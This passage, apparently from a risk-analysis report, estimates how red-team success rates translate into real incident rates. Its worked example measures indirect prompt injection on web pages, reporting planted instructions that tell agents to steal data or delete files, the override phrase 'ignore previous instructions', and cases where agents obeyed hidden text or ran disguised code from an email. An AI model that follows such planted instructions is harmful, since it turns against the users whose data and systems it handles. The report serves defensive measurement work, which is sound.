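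They call the model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and say some of its assumptions are false. They address this by choosing every input cautiously, for example by hiring red teamers more skilled than the expected attackers, so that the result is an upper limit. They acknowledge that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden developers for no benefit.

### Models of whole cyberattacks

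SaferAI, a French non-profit, has built a broader set of models for cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to states spying on each other. The model for each scenario multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

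An attack's chance of success can be broken into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving around inside it, and the attack fails if any step fails. If AI raises an attacker's chance of success on each of ten steps from 90% to 95%, the share of attacks that succeed rises from about 35% to about 60%.

For each scenario, the researchers first estimated risk without AI from crime statistics and case studies. They then asked how the factors would change for attackers using a model that could solve benchmark problems of a given difficulty. Nine security experts gave estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used eleven experts in a similar way and estimated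 that the models of that time raised the likelihood of success by 5–10%.

In the models, the AI available at the time raised risk in seven of the nine scenarios. But Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. That fits the earlier finding that the base rate is usually the weakest part of an estimate.

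These models don't include a red team's success rate because they assume that attackers have already bypassed the safeguards or are using an open model without any. This means they can't show how much a developer's safeguards help. Clymer and colleagues' model can, but only for one kind of harm at a time and with the number of attempts fixed. Someone could combine the two approaches by using red-team hours to lengthen each step that needs the AI's help.

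### Learning from exploited software flaws

In computer security, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses data on past attacks to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a given publicly known software flaw in the next 30 days. Each flaw gets a score between 0 and 1, updated daily. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original version, which estimated the probability of exploitation in the year after a flaw became public.

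According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the inputs to EPSS include the software's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, severity ratings, online mentions, and whether anyone has published code that exploits the flaw. Of these inputs, published exploit code is the most like a red-team success, since it proves that an attack can work. EPSS combines it with the other inputs and uses past data to estimate how much it matters.

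The third version was trained on 6.4 million observed exploitation attempts, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). It used 1,477 variables, compared with 16 in the first version. *SecScore* (2024) gives the third version's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, as 0.728, up from 0.299 for the first version and 0.451 for the second.

F1 combines efficiency and coverage, as *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines them. Efficiency is the share of prioritized flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the team prioritizes. If attackers exploit 1,000 of 20,000 flaws and a team fixes the 1,000 with the highest scores, its F1 would be 0.73 if 730 of the flaws it fixed were among those exploited. The team would have fixed 270 flaws that nobody exploited and left 270 exploited flaws open.

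Attackers exploit only a small minority of published flaws, so a security team that expected every demonstrated weakness to lead to an incident would waste most of its effort. Attackers probably use only a small minority of demonstrated jailbreaks too, but nobody has the data to determine the proportion.

AI developers lack several things they would need to copy EPSS. Software flaws have standard public identifiers, which let different companies record attacks on the same flaw. Jailbreaks have no such identifiers, and it can be unclear whether two differently worded prompts count as the same method. A flaw in a given version of a program also remains until somebody fixes it, whereas a jailbreak may work on one try in five and stop working after an unannounced update. Above all, EPSS needs reports of real attacks from many networks, while each AI company keeps its own reports.

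AI companies could keep their records confidential by sending them to a neutral body that publishes scores without releasing the underlying data, as the organization behind EPSS does. A developer could also start alone by listing every jailbreak its red team finds, with the date, success rate and effort required, and then recording how many accounts use each one over the following months. A few hundred entries would begin to show which red-team findings lead to real attacks.

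Even then, a score like EPSS would be only part of an incident rate. EPSS estimates whether attackers will exploit a flaw, but doesn't account for the damage or for any defences specific to the organization at risk.

### Attackers who choose the weakest target

Terrorism analysts have long calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, which has the same structure as the formula in this report. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that intelligent attackers choose targets partly by how vulnerable those targets are. Threat then depends on vulnerability, so estimating the two separately and multiplying them can give the wrong answer.

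Suppose a developer has two products. Attacks succeed 1% of the time on one and 19% of the time on the other, an average of 10%. The developer expects 1,000 attacks, multiplies by the average and predicts 100 successes. But if attackers aim 900 of those attacks at the weaker product, 172 will succeed. The developer then cuts the weaker product's success rate from 19% to 0.1%. If attackers keep targeting the products in the same proportions, about 2 attacks will succeed. If the 900 attacks move to the other product, all 1,000 will face its 1% success rate, and about 10 will succeed.

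One reply is that the multiplication still correctly accounts for past incidents, as long as the success rate describes the attacks people actually made on each product. In the example, doing the calculation separately for the two products gives a total of exactly 172. The objection applies to forecasts, particularly forecasts of what a new safeguard will achieve.

Another reply is that many attackers don't choose their targets so carefully. They can't see how often attacks on a product succeed, and many type a prompt they found somewhere and leave if it fails. I think this is true of curious testers but much less true of criminals with money at stake, who can try several products in an afternoon and keep using the one that works.

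Some analysts would replace the multiplication with game theory, modelling attackers who choose their best option after seeing the defences. This addresses the objection directly, but it requires knowing what attackers want and how likely they think they are to succeed, which may be harder to estimate than the base rate. A practical compromise is to do the multiplication three times, assuming first that attackers keep their current targets, then that they move to the weakest product, and then that more of them arrive because word has spread. If a safeguard looks worthwhile in all three cases, the developer can adopt it without knowing which case is right.

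### How uncertainty multiplies

Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. In the hypothetical estimate below, each central figure could be ten times too high or too low.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Success per campaign | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Harm per success | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Incidents per conversation | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 20,000 |

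The highest result is a million times the lowest.

If the errors in the three factors are independent, all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Suppose each range is a 95% interval and the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Independent errors on that scale add as squares, so the combined 95% interval extends by a factor of 10^√3, or about 54, on either side of the central estimate. It runs from roughly 1 in a billion conversations to 1 in 370,000, so the top is still nearly 3,000 times the bottom.

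The errors may well be correlated. If an operator has missed a group of skilled attackers, its estimates of the base rate, success rate and harm per success will probably all be too low. The true interval then lies somewhere between the two calculations.

Analysts usually handle more complicated cases with a Monte Carlo simulation, as Murray and colleagues do. A program draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows the overall uncertainty. Analysts still have to choose the ranges by judgement, and running more draws doesn't correct a badly chosen range.

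In the independent case, the average incident rate is about eight times the central estimate, because the rare high values are much larger than the rest. The average is the right figure to use when budgeting for expected damage.

By the same arithmetic, if a red team measured the success rate of real attackers to within 20%, the combined interval would shrink from a factor of 54 either way to a factor of 26. Also measuring the base rate to within a factor of two would reduce it to 11. After a reasonable amount of red teaming, a developer who wants a better incident estimate should spend any additional money on counting attackers.

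### When to give a number, a bound, a comparison or nothing

A developer can defend giving a single number for the incident rate when a random sample of real use contains at least a few dozen examples of the event and somebody has checked earlier forecasts made in the same way. Harassing replies from ChatGPT meet both conditions. At a rate of 60 per 100,000, a sample of 50,000 replies would contain about 30, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 40%. The developer should publish the number with the error found in earlier forecasts, which was almost a factor of two for harassment, and should call it a rate of bad replies unless it has also measured harm.

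A bound is better when an analyst can limit a factor but not estimate it. If at most 1 conversation in 10,000 begins a fraud campaign, then at most 1 in 10,000 leads to a successful one, even if every attack works. This bound requires no red-team result, but a limit on harm also requires a limit on victims per success. Analysts should also notice when they multiply cautious assumptions together. In the example above, multiplying three upper limits gives 1,000 times the central estimate, but the upper limit for the product is 54 times the central estimate if the errors are independent.

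Red-team results are most useful for comparisons. If the same attackers get the same time against two versions of a product, and their success rate falls from 8% to 2%, incidents caused by attackers should fall by about three-quarters, because the unknown base rate and harm per success cancel out in the ratio. This holds only if the test attacks resemble real ones and the change doesn't alter who attacks or what they do with a success. Results on OpenAI's challenging prompts failed to predict the direction of several large changes, so it is worth confirming the comparison on real traffic when possible.

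If the range for any factor is so wide that it could support any decision, the analyst should not publish an incident rate. This will often happen with mass-casualty attacks, where very few people would try and estimates of their number rest mostly on expert opinion, and with new kinds of agent that have no record of use. The developer can still report how many expert hours its safeguards withstood, against which attacks, and what it would need to observe before it could estimate a rate.

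## A worked example: instructions hidden in web pages

An AI agent that reads web pages can come across text that somebody planted to redirect it. For this kind of indirect prompt injection, researchers have measured both how often pages carry such instructions and how often models follow them, so we can carry out the whole estimate. The unit of use is one page read, and the part of the formula that concerns attackers becomes

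*harmful events per page read = share of pages with a planted instruction × share of those instructions the agent follows × harm per instruction followed*

Based on the public figures, an agent would follow roughly 8 planted instructions for every 100 million pages it reads, and few of those would hurt anyone.

### Red-team results for browser agents

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives separate results for browser agents. The test used attacks by professional red teamers in 129 simulated environments, with ten attempts in each. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to see the attack, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. The table covers models using extended thinking.

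| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Environments with a success, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

"Safeguards on" means auto mode, Anthropic's strongest setting. It combines probes, which inspect what the agent reads, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs the probes, so no customer gets the version in the middle columns. Customers who don't use auto mode get a level of protection between the two, which the table doesn't cover.

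The successes against Opus 5 were concentrated in 11 environments, so the ten attempts in each environment were probably alike. Where none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, the true rate would be below about 0.23% if the attempts were independent. Counting only the 129 environments raises that limit to 2.3%.

Safeguards don't always help this much. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

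OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge for agents like the one in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, but its GPT-6 Astra card has no figure for browsing alone. OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, on a Gray Swan benchmark that covers coding, tool use and computer use. That figure isn't comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, though both come from Gray Swan and allow 15 attempts. OpenAI's version of the benchmark has 1,810 attacks, while Anthropic's has 1,130. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0% on OpenAI's version and 20.0% on Anthropic's.

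VentureBeat's comparison of developers' safety documents lists no published prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* mentions attack success rates as high as 92% on an older Gray Swan benchmark for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. On the same benchmark, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, as did 63% of attackers who were allowed 100 attempts.

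For web pages, the rate per attempt is more useful. Someone who plants text on a public page gets roughly one attempt per visit and usually can't see how the agent reacted. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, in which attackers can refine their attacks against the test scenarios. Real attackers typically don't know how their target is set up, and each attempt makes detection more likely.

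### Counting instructions on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for planted instructions in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They took phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier research and security reports and swapped in alternative words to get 3,963 search phrases. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for these phrases and found 27,860 matches.

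Many matches were harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers grouped similar matches, and two reviewers decided which ones were instructions to an AI system and which only discussed such instructions. The reviewers checked samples of each other's work and settled disagreements by discussion. They accepted any match in an HTTP header (the technical information a server sends with a page) without further checks, because such phrases have no ordinary use there.

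The result was 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages. Out of 1.2 billion pages, that is about 8 pages per million, or 1 in 124,000.

This is a lower bound on how many pages carry instructions. A keyword search misses wordings nobody thought to search for, most other languages, disguised text and instructions inside images. Khodayari and colleagues cite a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that describes some disguised injections. A site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and send the crawler an innocent page. Nobody knows how many pages the search missed for these reasons.

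For some agents, though, 8 per million is too high. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections were in HTTP headers, which a browser never displays. An agent that works from screenshots or the page's text wouldn't receive them. Most injections in the body of a page are also invisible to a human reader, for example because the text is the same colour as the background. When the researchers opened the pages that had injections in ordinary page elements, they could confirm that only about 5% of those injections were visible.

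The count is also less precise than 9,676 pages would suggest, because those pages come from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). In the full collection, which adds results from two other search services, one request for a story appears on 1,463 pages from two hosts. If the crawl had missed those two hosts, the estimate could have been about 15% lower.

### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections in the full collection by purpose. One injection could have several purposes, so the rows overlap.

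| Purpose | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Override its instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a site, product or person | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

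The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, accounts for 3,504 injections, and 54 templates account for 95% of the total. Many seem to come from site owners who don't want AI companies collecting their pages. An agent that obeys one gives its user a useless answer, which is annoying but rarely does lasting harm.

The most dangerous groups are small. Ten pages contain instructions to steal data, and 141 contain instructions to run a harmful command, such as deleting files or database tables (counted under disruption in the table). Together they make up at most 151 of the collection's 11,722 pages, or 1.3%. If the same share holds in Common Crawl, about one in every 10 million pages an agent reads would be of this kind.

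Promotional injections are harder to classify. A hidden request for a positive review could lead somebody to buy a worse product, and 48 injections are meant to get a job applicant past an automated screening system. An analyst has to decide whether promotional injections count as harmful before looking at the totals, because they appear on about eight times as many pages as the data theft and harmful commands.

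### How often models comply

To test whether the planted instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 with different wordings. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. People then read every response to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
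|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The full response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text were redirected most often, 8.0% of the time. The researchers think a page's code helps models resist because it shows that the text was hidden, whereas a planted instruction in plain text looks like any other sentence. However, some of the apparent resistance occurred because pages in the longer formats didn't fit into some models' memory, so those models produced no summary and couldn't follow the instruction. Excluding these failures raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%.

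I think these percentages are rough. Each wording counted once in the sample, but on the web a few templates account for most of the pages. If models resist the random-numbers template unusually well, the share of instructions they follow in ordinary browsing will be lower than in the trials. The plain-text figure may also include trials in which the model saw no instruction, because reducing a page to its text removes instructions planted in its headers or comments.

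The model was also only asked to summarize. An agent that can send email or run commands might be more likely to follow a planted instruction, or it might have extra safeguards that stop it. The trials measure whether the text changed the model's answer, so we can't infer from them how often an agent would take a harmful action. In six trials, the model pointed out the planted instruction but still obeyed it.

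### Multiplying the two rates

The trials as a whole had a compliance rate of about 1.6%, and the structured formats gave 1.1% or less, so 1% is a reasonable round figure. Then

*8 in 1,000,000 × 1 in 100 = 8 in 100,000,000*

A service whose agents read a billion pages a day would meet about 8,000 pages with planted instructions and follow about 80 of them.

Most of those 80 would be pranks, requests for random numbers or attempts to protect content. At the 1.3% share, about one a day would try to steal data or run a harmful command. Including promotion brings the total to about ten. Even the one dangerous instruction a day that a model starts to follow may cause no harm. An agent that tries to delete files, for example, does no damage if it can't access any.

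The calculation assumes that agents visit pages in the same proportions as the crawl, which they probably don't. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular domains, and much higher ones beyond the top 100,000. An agent that mostly reads well-known sites would meet fewer planted instructions than estimated. But job listings and shopping pages had higher rates even on some popular sites, and people may well send agents to those pages.

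Eighty a day is also an average, and daily totals could vary widely. Suppose someone plants an instruction on one page that agents read a million times a day. At 1% compliance, agents would follow it 10,000 times in a day, 125 times the usual total for the whole service. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that one planted text can compromise any agent that processes it. An estimate based on ordinary days leaves such events out almost entirely.

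### Rare attacks and weak attacks

The table shows how much of the gap between the red-team rate and the incident rate comes from the rarity of attacks, and how much from their weakness. It keeps the frequency of attacks at 8 pages per million and changes only the success rate.

| Success rate | Source of the rate | Instructions followed per billion pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Full server responses in the summary trials | 16 |
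| 1% | Round figure for the summary trials | 80 |
| 3.7% | Red-team attacks on Opus 5, safeguards off | 300 |
| 8% | Small models given plain text | 640 |
| 31.5% | Red-team attacks on Opus 4.8, safeguards off | 2,500 |
| 100% | Every planted instruction works | 8,000 |

The 31.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 is about 4 million times the estimated rate of 8 followed instructions per 100 million pages. The rarity of planted instructions accounts for a factor of 124,000, and lower compliance with them accounts for a factor of about 30. With Opus 5's attack success rate of 3.7%, the compliance factor falls to about 4.

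The factor of 30 reflects differences between the tests as well as how weak the attacks are. The summary trials used different models from Anthropic's test, and their judge counted any change of task as a success, whereas Anthropic's program checked whether the agent had carried out the attack. Running the 100 planted instructions through Anthropic's 129 environments would give a cleaner comparison. But even a large error in this factor wouldn't change the conclusion that rarity explains most of the gap.

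That is reassuring for now, though the developer doesn't control it. Suppose a company replaced Opus 5 with a model as easy to redirect as Opus 4.8, with the safeguards off. Against attacks of red-team quality, the model would follow 2,500 hidden instructions per billion pages, up from 300. This would be a serious loss of security, but it would still affect only 1 page in 400,000, and hardly any user would notice.

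### Google's scan and the trend

In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl that used a similar method. Google searched for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each one was out of place on the page, and had people review the remaining cases. Google describes mostly pranks, attempts to guide AI summaries, search-engine promotion and efforts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading.

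Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some instructions to delete a user's files. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google thought the file-deleting instruction it gave as an example was unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods security researchers published in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but took the reuse of templates across several domains as a sign of organized tooling.

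Google repeated its scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more cases in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that growth continued, the number would triple in a year. The estimate of one dangerous instruction a day is based on pages from October 2025, so at that rate it would now be about three a day.

I wouldn't rely on that projection. Google gives the percentage without the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The smaller rise could easily be chance, and one website that copies the same text onto many pages could produce either. The 32% also covers only malicious instructions, so we can't apply it to all planted ones. Among the pages that Khodayari and colleagues found, about two-thirds of those with an archived copy from a year earlier already carried an injection then, which suggests a more stable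 practice.

### Emails, social media and better attackers

The estimate covers instructions on public web pages that any agent might visit. It doesn't cover an attacker who sends a document or an email to a particular person. That attacker chooses how often the agent encounters the instruction, so how common such instructions are on the public web is irrelevant.

TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security firm Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent with access to a Gmail account. Manus recognized a plainly written malicious instruction and warned the owner. When the researchers disguised code in an email, Manus ran it and warned the owner afterwards. The flaw has since been fixed, but many people are exposed to attacks of this type. A 2026 consumer report that TechRadar quotes found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email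 and 33% had given them access to a web browser.

Suppose a criminal emails the same planted instruction to 10,000 people whose agents read their messages. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, 20 agents would follow the instruction on average. The web estimate was about one dangerous instruction a day for a service reading a billion pages. An ordinary criminal's email would probably do worse than the benchmark's attacks, which had proved effective against several models. Because everyone gets the same message, the 10,000 outcomes would also be far from independent, and the attack might work on nobody or on thousands of people.

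Social media is missing from the estimate because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login or forbid crawling. This probably leaves out the easiest places to plant an instruction. An attacker must own or have access to a website to put text in its headers, but anyone can comment under a popular post. In the pages Khodayari and colleagues could search, comments and other user contributions accounted for 220 of the 12,075 injections. That share could be much higher on sites made up almost entirely of user contributions. Google says injections have been seen on social media and it will study them separately.

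Attackers could also start using the published methods that Google hardly saw. This would raise the success rate, and probably the frequency of attacks too, because a method that works gives more people a reason to try. Suppose pages with dangerous instructions become ten times as common and the instructions work as well as the red team's did on Opus 4.8 without safeguards. A service reading a billion pages a day would then encounter about 1,000 of these pages and follow the instructions on about 315, up from one. At Opus 5's 3.7% rate, it would follow the instructions on about 37. The model's defences would therefore matter far more than they do now.

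### Checking against known incidents

At an estimated one per day, the imagined service would follow about 365 dangerous instructions a year. If we guess that 1 in 10 of those would cause real harm, and that 1 in 10 of the harmful cases would enter the public record, we would expect about four recorded incidents a year.

Most of the evidence so far is of planted instructions and researchers' demonstrations, and little of it concerns victims. Khodayari et al. and Google both found instructions on web pages, but neither traced any to a person who lost money or data. The Manus case shows that an attack could work on a real product, but testers carried it out, so it counts as a red-team success and not as an incident.

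This sparse record is consistent with the estimate, but also with many others. If only 1 in 100 harmful cases became public, the expected number of recorded incidents would fall from four a year to fewer than one. The check can only reveal whether the estimate is far too low. Under the original guesses, 1,000 dangerous instructions followed per day would produce more than 3,600 recorded incidents a year, and nothing in these investigations points to harm on that scale.

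Victims may also be unable to identify the cause. Someone whose agent sends a private file to a stranger might find out weeks later, after the page has changed, and the instruction was probably never visible on the page.

Companies that run agents could do a much better check by scanning the pages their agents actually read, which would also remove the assumption that agents browse as the crawl does. Planted instructions are so rare that most of the flagged pages could easily be false alarms, so people would have to read a sample of them. For the confirmed cases, the companies could then check the agent's log to see what the agent did next.
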